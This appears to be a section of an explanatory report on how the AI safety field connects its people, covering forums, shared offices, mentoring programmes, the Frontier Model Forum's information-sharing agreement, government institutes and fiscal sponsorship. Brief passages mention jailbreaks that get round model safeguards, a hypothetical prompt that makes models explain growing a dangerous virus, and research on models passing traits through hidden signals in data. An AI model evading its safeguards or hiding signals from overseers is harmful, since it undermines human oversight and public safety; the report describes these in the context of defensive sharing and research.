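The forum has done more for readers. Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley nonprofit behind both sites, estimates that getting into the field from public material took over 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Lightcone was appealing for donations when it repeated these figures, but it also quoted Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who thought the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

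Company employees can read all of this, but those who need clearance to publish cannot easily reply, and no admission rule can fix that. Votes and promotions are also not peer review. *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a new journal intended to assess work more rigorously than a blog post's readers do.

Running a forum of this kind is expensive. In 2025, Lightcone used about $1.7 million in donations for LessWrong and its other projects, excluding its conference venue. Those projects included work on other websites, so LessWrong alone cost less. New content on LessWrong more than tripled that year, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, so the staff had to rebuild their moderation tools. They also spent about eight months of staff time reorganising the site's code.

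People had a similar argument about cost on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. In *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?*, one commenter put the figure at $2 million a year and called the site "a glorified subreddit". The forum's team said it worked like a technology start-up, with most of the money going on development that might be useful later. Both sites could presumably run with fewer programmers for a while, but the large number of machine-written posts suggests that moderation is getting harder to cut.

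### Chat workspaces and mailing lists

A chat workspace can cost almost nothing to run, because members supply the content and a few moderators keep order. The AI Alignment Slack is the main example. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* calls it the largest real-time community but doesn't give an exact number of members. That number would be a poor measure of activity anyway, because people who lose interest seldom close their accounts.

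Visitors cannot tell from an invitation link how often a group's members talk. AISafety.com's list of *In-person AI safety communities*, which also covers online groups, gives each one an activity level. It rates the European Network for AI Safety, which connects researchers and local organisers across Europe through meetings and a Slack, as "active", and an online coworking space for effective altruists as "semi-active".

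Many of the more useful groups have no public link. One contributor to *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication*, a user-compiled list, knew of an invitation-only mailing list for technical AI safety run by 80,000 Hours but could not find out how to join. Two training programmes had Slack workspaces that were probably for participants only. In *How can I join EA Slack spaces focused on AI governance?*, somebody asked whether a Slack workspace for AI governance existed and how to request access.

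People speak more freely when they know who else is listening, so there are good reasons to keep some groups closed, but a closed group can still publish its entry rule. For example, another contributor to the list of channels was preparing a chat for people who fund alignment work, open to anyone who could show they had directed at least $10,000 to it. This rule excludes nearly everyone, but it lets people tell in advance whether it is worth applying, which they can't do with the Alignment Forum.

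### Directories and maps

AISafety.com began as a "list of lists". Søren Elverlin, who had bought the domain in 2017, paid for its development himself and relied heavily on volunteers. *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* credits 80,000 Hours as the source of its job listings, another site, AISafety.info, as the source of its reading guide, and Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group, as the source of its lists of communities, events, funders and projects.

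The site now receives about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, according to its *About us* page. This covers one full-time and one part-time salary, plus costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers help with particular projects, and any visitor can suggest a listing or a correction. The directories include the map of the field, a list of funders and a list of at least 14 advisers newcomers can talk to.

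Most of the work is checking whether listings have changed. Robertson, who manages the project, wrote that otherwise useful lists "generally become outdated over time", and published a timetable to prevent this. Someone looks for new events and programmes twice a week, checks every two weeks whether applications have opened or closed, and fully reviews most of the directories every three months. The job list updates automatically from the 80,000 Hours database, which saves work but also copies any mistakes in that database.

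Robertson has also tracked down people who posted lists of project ideas, in some cases two years earlier, to ask what they would change before the ideas were added to the site. A volunteer who enjoys designing a new map may not want to spend the next two years on this kind of upkeep.

The people who most need a directory are new to the field and may not recognise a stale entry. The Alignment Forum's guide for beginners recommends four introductory series of posts. One reader who followed it literally in late 2021 started with the first series, found it a confusing introduction, and did not realise how much else there was to read. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. The forum has left the recommendations in place, with the complaints below them.

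People also keep building directories that duplicate existing ones. AISafety.com reported over 100 in-person communities, while *Join a community*, a guide for newcomers, lists about 60. In *AI Safety Discord community requesting help*, the founder of a days-old chat group promised to maintain its own section on jobs and funding and to add a wiki. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to grantmakers, refers readers to AISafety.com's funding list as "another database".

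Some of this duplication is useful. The funder bulletin includes each grantmaker's estimated giving and a description of what it is looking for, which helps applicants more than a list of deadlines alone. But two lists of the same facts take twice as much checking, and when they differ, readers have to work out which is more recent. An editor with something to add would usually do better to send it to an existing directory, if its maintainers respond to messages.

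### Closures and changes of hands

The contents of these channels often remain available after the people who first ran them leave. AI Safety Support kept a database of training programmes, which a volunteer known as plex turned into a public site, aisafety.training, according to *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. AISafety.com later merged that site's newsletter into its own weekly email. AI Safety Support closed, partly for lack of money. Its AI Alignment Slack continued, although JJ Hepburn wanted someone else to take ownership of it.

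Nonlinear, an organisation that supported AI safety projects, funded the first map of the field in 2023 through a bounty, a one-off reward for completing a task. When a commenter on *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* asked how the map would be funded in future, its maker knew of no plans. The map survived because AISafety.com rebuilt it in April 2025. A bounty is a cheap way to get a directory made, but it gives nobody a reason to maintain it.

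The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The trial version opened in July 2018 and the full launch followed on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The table lists the main channels still open in December 2026, according to their operators' sites.

| Channel | Published size | Earlier form or operator | Recent activity |
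|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | Over 23,000 subscribers | Same operator | Fortnightly; issue 86 on 24 November 2026 |
| AI Safety Events & Training | No figure | Two separate newsletters | Weekly in June 2026 |
| AI Alignment Slack | "Thousands" of members | AI Safety Support | Open to new members |
| AI Alignment Forum | 50–100 full members in 2021 | Agent Foundations Forum | Takes submissions from non-members |
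| AISafety.com map | 16 categories | AISafety.world | Full sweep planned every three months |

LessWrong is less secure than its traffic suggests. At the end of 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed a total of $1,457,155 in June 2026, only about $57,000 above that threshold, although the total may not include every gift. Lightcone has promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content if it closes. This would save the archive, but both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum would need new moderators.

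## Shared offices and joint research projects

Researchers can learn what others are working on through online channels and discuss it for a day or two at a workshop, but joint research usually takes longer contact. In shared offices, people from different employers sit side by side and can find out whether they have anything to work on together. In matched projects, an experienced researcher first proposes a question, then picks a team from the applicants and works with them for several months.

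### Constellation in Berkeley

The nonprofit Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley, California, where most of the researchers work for other organisations. Constellation's *Events Coordinator*, a job advertisement from April 2026, puts attendance at over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations in industry, academia, government and the nonprofit sector. Hundreds more come for shorter visits each year. Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, an advertisement from February 2025, gave a weekly figure of over 100, about half as many. Two hundred people would be nearly a fifth of the field's 2025 headcount, although the headcount may have missed the fellows and visitors among them.

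In November 2026 Constellation's interim chief executive was Nicole Ross, who had previously led its events and collaboration team. It listed 33 staff, including an IT specialist and an executive chef. Eight of the 33 worked on research programmes, including fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI and Constellation's own Astra Fellowship.

Constellation offers short visits or continuing access to people and teams it selects, and its incubator gives new organisations office space and operational help. Its *Visiting Fellowship* is probably the most useful of these for linking institutions, because fellows continue their existing work. Each quarter, the fellowship admits a new group from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments for three to six months. Applicants should already be working full-time on AI safety or a closely related area.

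Constellation pays for its fellows' travel, housing, meals and office space, but not a stipend. This suits people whose employers keep paying them. Independent researchers have to cover their own living costs, though Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

The fellowship has no compulsory activities, but Constellation expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average and does not let them take part remotely. In May 2025 Constellation aimed the fellowship at people who had not spent much time in its office, and it wanted to make visits easier for those outside the Bay Area. Fellows can stay for at most six months in any two years. This limit gives more people a turn, but fellows from outside the Bay Area have to leave at about the time they have got to know everyone.

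### LISA in London

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its research centre in September 2023 to house small organisations, training programmes and individual researchers under one roof. LASR Labs, a research programme that works from the centre, named Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, ARENA and Pivotal as its neighbours in 2026. BlueDot and ARENA teach courses on AI safety, and Pivotal runs a research fellowship.

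LISA's *Membership overview* describes two kinds of membership. People who mainly work elsewhere can become visiting members, who may use the communal areas, book desks and join LISA's Slack. Member organisations can reserve fixed desks or private offices and run events or whole programmes at LISA. Early on, LISA planned to admit members through a rigorous selection process that relied on an advisory board.

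LISA can also withdraw membership at its complete discretion from organisations, their employees and participants in visiting programmes. Any office needs a way to remove someone who makes other people's work harder, but a rule this broad gives researchers little protection if they fall out with the management, and London has few similar offices they could move to.

Donations pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant to LISA of £1,268,000 in March 2025 and two earlier grants of £640,000 and £563,600, nearly £2.5 million in all. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees, including the chair, Charles Ciumei KC, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Kidd and Gleave both know what researchers need from an office, but MATS has also used LISA's desks, so Kidd helps oversee an organisation that MATS depends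 on.

Other organisations offer desks alongside their main work. FAR.AI has a co-working space in Berkeley, and its job advert *Co-working Space Manager* seeks someone to run the space and track members' satisfaction. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, experimented with offering co-working space in a new London office in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

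### How a lunch becomes a project

An office gives people many more chances to meet than a workshop does. A visiting fellow who came in three days a week for 13 weeks, and had lunch each day with three people picked at random from 199 others, would meet about 89 of them, compared with perhaps seven people in scheduled meetings at a two-day workshop. The real number is lower because people don't choose their seats at random. But those who keep sitting with the same group see each other repeatedly, which is how they learn whose judgement to trust.

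Collaboration can then begin with little commitment. Two people discover they are stuck on related problems, and one reads the other's draft or shares some code. If that goes well, they might plan a small experiment. Either can drop out early without much awkwardness, whereas two strangers who agree at a conference to write a paper together take a bigger risk.

LISA's organisers try to connect researchers through lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and groups that discuss recent papers. They also invite people from outside. LISA's *Dine & Align*, a dinner for 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes, had 61 attendees.

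LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* gives several examples of connections made through its shared office. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a small research company, met her first full-time research hire, a former ARENA participant, there. Marius Hobbhahn credited LISA with several research collaborations at Apollo. BlueDot found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the UK government. A civil servant working with BlueDot also came in regularly and could talk to researchers directly.

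The most informative account is by Henry Sleight, who then worked for MATS. He reported that one MATS researcher had taken a job at a LISA member organisation and that several others had decided to work on projects with LISA members. To his knowledge, the researchers had not worked closely with these people before. Most other accounts do not separate new partnerships from old ones.

LISA published these accounts itself, and their writers all benefited from the space. At least one dates from 2023, when the office was new. The accounts don't show how many people shared the office for months without starting a project with anyone there. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised a paper by two researchers who had worked at LISA while he mentored them. But both were in his MATS group, so LISA may have provided only office space.

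Constellation's *Network & Research* makes the stronger claim that some papers exist only because their authors met at the centre. It features four papers, including one on how language models can pass on traits through hidden signals in data. It also credits the centre with improving papers that would have existed anyway, but does not separate the two groups. Sam Marks of Anthropic says that talking to people at Constellation helped form his views on the risks from AI and on which research to prioritise. Such conversations can stop someone spending a year on an unpromising question, but they can also lead everyone in the building to favour the same few questions.

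### SPAR and AI Safety Camp

In a matched project, people agree to work together before they know each other well. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by the training organisation Kairos, offers such projects remotely and part-time over three months. For autumn 2025, SPAR offered more than 80 projects, nearly twice as many as in the previous round, and expected to accept over 200 mentees. The next round, from 16 February to 16 May 2026, had more than 130 projects, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far. According to SPAR, the mentors included people from Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

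SPAR mentors propose projects, and applicants choose which ones to apply for. Mentors review applications as they arrive, which favours people who apply early. SPAR encourages people to apply even if they don't match a project's criteria exactly, because many past mentees did not. Since many mentors make the decisions, an applicant whom one mentor overlooks may appeal to another, unlike at a workshop with a single selection committee.

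SPAR asks mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors for 2 to 10. Mentors get help with their research, and mentees get to work with someone who might not otherwise have replied to them. The programme ends with a demo day, where people from other safety organisations can see the results.

AI Safety Camp accepts project proposals from people with some research experience, who need not be senior. The organisers help each project lead turn their idea into a plan, then open applications for team members, and the lead decides who joins. The 11th edition ran online from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects, and the organisers expect everyone to work 10 hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, writes in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that the camp serves new researchers outside the Bay Area and London.

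Early in its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp reported 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects ranging from the mathematical theory of agents to copyright lawsuits. The camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* later put the total at 159. The later count may include project leads, since the difference of 29 is close to the number of projects.

The camp's 159 people were split into 26 teams averaging about six members, so an average team contained about 15 pairs. That makes about 390 pairs, or 3.1% of the 12,561 possible pairs in the camp, which is about the same share as scheduled meetings cover at a workshop. But members of a camp team meet every week for three months and have a task to finish together, so they find out whether a colleague does what they promised, which they couldn't learn from a half-hour conversation.

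### MATS and the supply of mentors

MATS pairs people in a similar way, but they work full-time and in person. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for June to August. MATS planned to connect fellows with individual mentors or research groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. At 40 hours a week, a fellow works about 500 hours over the summer, compared with about 130 for a member of an AI Safety Camp team.

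| Programme | Round | Projects or mentors | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | Over 80 projects | Over 200 expected | SPAR |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | Over 130 projects | No figure | SPAR |
| AI Safety Camp | 9th edition, 2024 | 26 projects | 130, later given as 159 | AI Safety Camp |
| AI Safety Camp | 11th edition, 2026 | 27 public projects | No figure | AI Safety Camp |
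| MATS | Summer 2026 | 100 mentors | 120 planned | MATS |

These figures suggest that good mentors are scarce and that each programme handles the shortage differently. MATS planned for nearly one mentor per fellow. SPAR expected about two and a half mentees per project in autumn 2025. If a mentor gives the minimum of two hours a week and sees each mentee separately, each mentee gets less than 50 minutes. At the maximum of 10 hours, each mentee gets four hours.

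The 130 projects in SPAR's spring round would take 260 to 1,300 hours of mentors' time a week, or roughly the work of 7 to 33 full-time researchers. That is a lot for a small field, although the mentees' work will offset some of it. Demand is also high. A comment beside SPAR's last reminder before the January 2026 deadline gave a figure of 1,500 applications, but it was unclear for which round.

A programme can find more mentors by requiring less research experience. SPAR typically looks for the experience of a late-stage PhD student or someone who has been through MATS. AI Safety Camp asks for less, which makes room for more people and more unusual ideas. But a team led by an independent researcher may connect its members only to each other, whereas a mentor at Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute can also introduce them to colleagues. The number of organisers also limits how many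 projects a programme can run. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp would commit to only 25 projects with two organisers but thought it could host 35 with three.

### Two cities and everyone else

In a testimonial for LISA, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that London needs a shared space because it has many safety researchers, strong universities nearby and offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is right that an office works best where there are already people to fill it. But the same reasoning leads organisations to keep opening offices in the Bay Area and London. A shared office in another city would bring together a smaller group of people who have fewer other ways to meet.

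Some programmes combine an office with a matched project. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers fellows desks and meals at LISA, a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and help with accommodation and travel. Mentors come from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and elsewhere, so a fellow works with a mentor from one institution and eats lunch with people from several others. This is probably the best arrangement for someone who can move to London for nine weeks. People with children, a job they cannot leave or visa restrictions are more likely to be able to do SPAR or AI Safety Camp, which they can join from home. However, they miss the unplanned conversations that make an office useful.

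### When the programme ends

Most teams have no reason to stay together after the three months end. The members have other jobs or degrees, the mentor may soon take on new people, and nobody employs the team as a whole, so several programmes offer extensions. MATS planned to let some fellows continue for six months or more, and Pivotal reports that about 70% of its recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Many former LASR Labs participants have also continued working with their supervisors.

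Part-time teams struggle more, sometimes even before the programme ends. AI Safety Camp wanted to pay stipends partly as a "commitment device", so that young researchers would not need side jobs. Still, some of its projects continue after the camp. It reports that the 2025 edition led to published papers, grants for follow-up research and moves into full-time safety work.

After a team breaks up, its lead still knows several people well enough to recommend them to an employer or another collaborator. However, a mentee who does well may end up working for the mentor's employer. This is good for both of them, but their relationship then no longer connects two institutions.

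### Company researchers as mentors

SPAR's list of mentors shows that at least some company staff can take part. But employment contracts often restrict outside work in the employer's line of business, which for a safety researcher at an AI company could cover almost any project worth proposing. A mentor who gets permission still has to choose a question that does not depend on unreleased models or confidential results, so outsiders will tend to work on questions less closely related to the company's main problems. A placement with a whole research group, as at MATS, probably makes these restrictions easier to handle, because the company can settle the terms in advance.

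A company's limits on disclosure still apply in a shared office, and an OpenAI researcher may find those limits harder to remember over lunch with friends at Constellation than on a conference stage. If company review delays a joint paper by a few months, that matters little to the company researcher, but the other author may need the paper for a job application.

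## Coordination run by companies and governments

Safety researchers at competing companies sometimes have urgent reasons to share confidential information. For example, one of them might find a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The people who maintain the safeguards at the other companies quickly need the exact wording. A workshop is a poor place to share it, because any of 200 guests could repeat it. The prompt may also reveal how the finder's employer filters requests, which is a trade secret, and the company's reviewers may take longer to clear it than the other firms can safely wait.

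Competition law is another obstacle, though charities and universities seldom face it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that cooperation between AI companies could raise suspicions that they are restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market or exchanging commercially sensitive information. Until 2024, the US competition authorities' joint guidelines acknowledged that rivals sometimes need to work together. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead thinks the possibility of a case may deter companies from cooperating, even if their fears have little legal basis.

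How much antitrust law matters depends on what the companies want to agree on. A firm that learns of a harmful prompt can fix its own product and keep competing, but firms that pause development together come much closer to restricting output. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", in which large firms protect themselves from smaller ones.

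### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit launched in July 2023, is the main standing body for contact between the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, which is modest given the size of its six member companies.

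Each Forum member has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. Specialists are more likely to meet in the Forum's four workstreams. These cover biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' written plans for managing the most severe risks.

The biology group holds bi-monthly meetings of company staff and outside biosafety experts. In a March 2025 brief, it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those to publish, those to show only to trusted experts, and those to keep private. The tiers could also help people outside the member companies, such as a university group deciding how widely to share its tests of a model's knowledge of viruses.

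### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Earlier, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), the Forum had simply notified researchers doing similar work at the other firms.

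Members may share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data
- threats, such as details of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses, including safety testing, safety research and improving safeguards. A company that received the virus prompt could use it to strengthen its filters, but presumably not to improve its model's biology capabilities.

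In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the Forum had used its members' information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

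Much less is public about how the exchange works. Felstead noted in 2025 that the Forum had disclosed very few details. In its two 2026 updates, the Forum did not disclose how many items members have shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether some companies contribute much more than others. It also did not explain who inside a company may see an item or what happens to a member that misuses one. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms in the first year, but outsiders cannot check this. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but a yearly count of items in each category would reveal little sensitive information and would show how much members use the channel.

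The founders wanted the Forum to share information among companies and with governments and other interested parties. By May 2026 it had tried sharing information only among its members, although it planned to include other frontier companies and was exploring how to share with governments. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it to one of the six member companies, but that company may not pass it on to the others.

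### The AI Safety Fund

Outside researchers have more to gain from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023. The Forum's four founding companies funded it along with three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, an individual donor. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The second, in November 2025, gave over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000.

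One grant went to SecureBio for a test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments on viruses. The test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. SecureBio has made it available to company safety teams, regulators and academics, so people who may never meet can compare models using the same questions. This is a useful way to connect institutions, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything about an unreleased model.

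The Meridian Institute originally ran the fund, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's members are AI companies, so it now manages money for independent tests of its own members' models. It intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent gaps in safety research. This probably makes the fund more useful to the companies, but less open to people who think the companies are asking the wrong questions.

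### Two companies at a time

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which they evaluated each other's models for signs of misalignment. A rival's testers use methods they developed separately, so they are less likely than a company's own testers to share its developers' blind spots. They also know from their own work how such models tend to go wrong, which few outside auditors do.

Felstead argues that direct relationships of this kind allow closer technical work and more binding commitments than an intermediary does. For example, two companies could share computing power for safety tests, or agree to pause if a test result crosses a set threshold. Felstead sees the Forum as better suited to general principles and some information sharing.

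This seems right for two companies, but the work multiplies as more join. The Forum's six members make 15 pairs, so if each company tested all the others, a round would take 30 evaluations. Each pair would also have to agree on what its testers could see and publish. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test each other's models before release. This could catch problems before they reached the public, but it would also give rivals an early look at a product.

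### Government institutes

Governments can talk to all the companies without competing with any of them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical bodies with no regulatory powers. They mainly tested advanced models, but also did research, worked on standards and connected governments, industry and the public. Such a body can connect people through events like the UK institute's alignment conference, which recruited mathematicians and software specialists from outside the field.

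In 2024 the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Two years later, people in the industry still doubted that the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had enough expertise or money to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This complaint served the interests of companies planning their own safety body, but a dozen people could hardly have kept up with several large developers.

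Companies may speak more openly to officials who cannot fine them, but they can also withdraw the access to unreleased models that the institutes depend on. Araujo and colleagues report that critics considered the institutes' relationship with industry productive but so close that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies by law to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce the rules and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. There is no draft legislation yet.

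The Forum has warned that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can oblige them to report to a regulator. The Forum has an obvious interest in light reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable. Companies may become more guarded in informal conversations with Australia's institute once it works alongside an enforcer, even as it gains access they cannot refuse.

The institutes also have their own network. In September 2024 the US government announced the first meeting of what it then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, planned for San Francisco that November. Seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar at the time: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France. Their roles differed, in that the EU's AI Office regulates companies, for instance, while France put more emphasis on innovation. China had a separate AI Safety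 Network with little government involvement, so events such as FAR.AI's Seoul workshop may be a more practical way for researchers to meet Chinese colleagues.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff from competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate pause. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories also included staff from Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*).

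The signatories argued that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard name for this problem. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement helped establish "common knowledge". People at different companies could now see that others shared their concern, and knew that those others could see it too. This is a form of contact, but a limited one, because people can sign without speaking to each other.

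Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped staff organise their joint statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The staff's personal comments show that they had settled little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

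The letter was only partly independent of the signatories' employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed it, so junior staff there took little risk by signing too. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer also signed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

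Other letters put staff more clearly at odds with management. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees later urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

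### Plans for a standards authority

Schulman had hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

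*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then hoped to launch the authority without it by early 2027.

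This would go well beyond the Forum's voluntary exchange if the authority could enforce its standards, but its powers were still unclear in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but Gomez has a point about who writes the rules, because three companies that certify their own auditors could set requirements that suit their budgets and that a smaller developer could not meet.

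On 4 December, King Charles hosted executives from six technology companies at Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent its regional policy leader. Such meetings may help companies agree on general aims, but they do little to connect the researchers who would have to carry out those aims.

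### Compared with independent bodies

| Body | Access to confidential work | Speed | Control | Someone without an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity workshop | Only what guests may disclose | Depends on the next event | Organisers, often with company staff on the committee | May apply |
| Frontier Model Forum | Three agreed categories | No published figures | Member companies | Cannot join |
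| Two-company testing | Whatever the two agree | Depends on their negotiations | The two companies | No role |
| Government institute | Whatever companies allow, unless the law requires more | Depends on staff and agreements | Government | May attend some events |
| Employees' letter | None needed | Over 1,100 names on the first day | Signatories and nonprofit organisers | Cannot sign |

The Forum should be the fastest of these for sharing an urgent warning, because its members have already agreed on what they may share and how they may use it. They reached that agreement 20 months after the Forum's launch. A charity can organise a workshop on a new subject much sooner, and it can invite critics no company would choose.

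Independent bodies matter most to people excluded from the other arrangements. Someone working alone on a grant, for example, can still present a poster in Oxford or join a SPAR project. But a mentor from one of the companies cannot share what the companies tell each other in confidence, even about a weakness that all six members of the Forum already know.

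## Fiscal sponsorship and other organisational support

A researcher with no employer may have trouble even receiving a grant. Some grantmakers, most often private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts), will pay only a public charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. A small team could set up its own charity, but Ashgro's *FAQs* describe this as complex, expensive and time-consuming, and often not worth it for a short project. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who helped to found LISA, also list legal set-up among the barriers facing new safety organisations. Ashgro sells a solution and LISA was planning to offer one, so both have an interest in emphasising the problem, but few researchers would want to spend their first months setting up a charity.

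Once a team has funding, someone still has to write contracts, run payroll, handle tax in each country where a member lives, and report the team's spending to the funder. A colleague from abroad may need a visa, which often requires an employer willing to sponsor it. Universities and companies have departments for this work, but in a team of three, one of the researchers does it, probably for the first time.

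### From application to exit

Fiscal sponsorship puts an existing charity between the funder and the project. Raft, a small sponsor, describes its first steps in *How we work*. The project applies and meets the staff, the board decides whether to accept it, and the two sides then reach an agreement and confirm who will lead the project. Ashgro looks for AI safety projects that are funded mainly by grants or donations and are too small or too temporary to run a charity. Its examples are an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy group. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries, but US charity law forbids it to support election candidates and limits how much its projects can lobby for legislation.

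A fiscal sponsorship agreement should state who owns the project's assets, who controls its money and what leaving will cost. According to Nonprofit Brief's *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* (2026), most disputes that damage these relationships concern something the agreement did not specify. For researchers, one such matter is who owns their work. Superbloom, which sponsors technology projects, owns the intellectual property a project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise (Superbloom, 2026).

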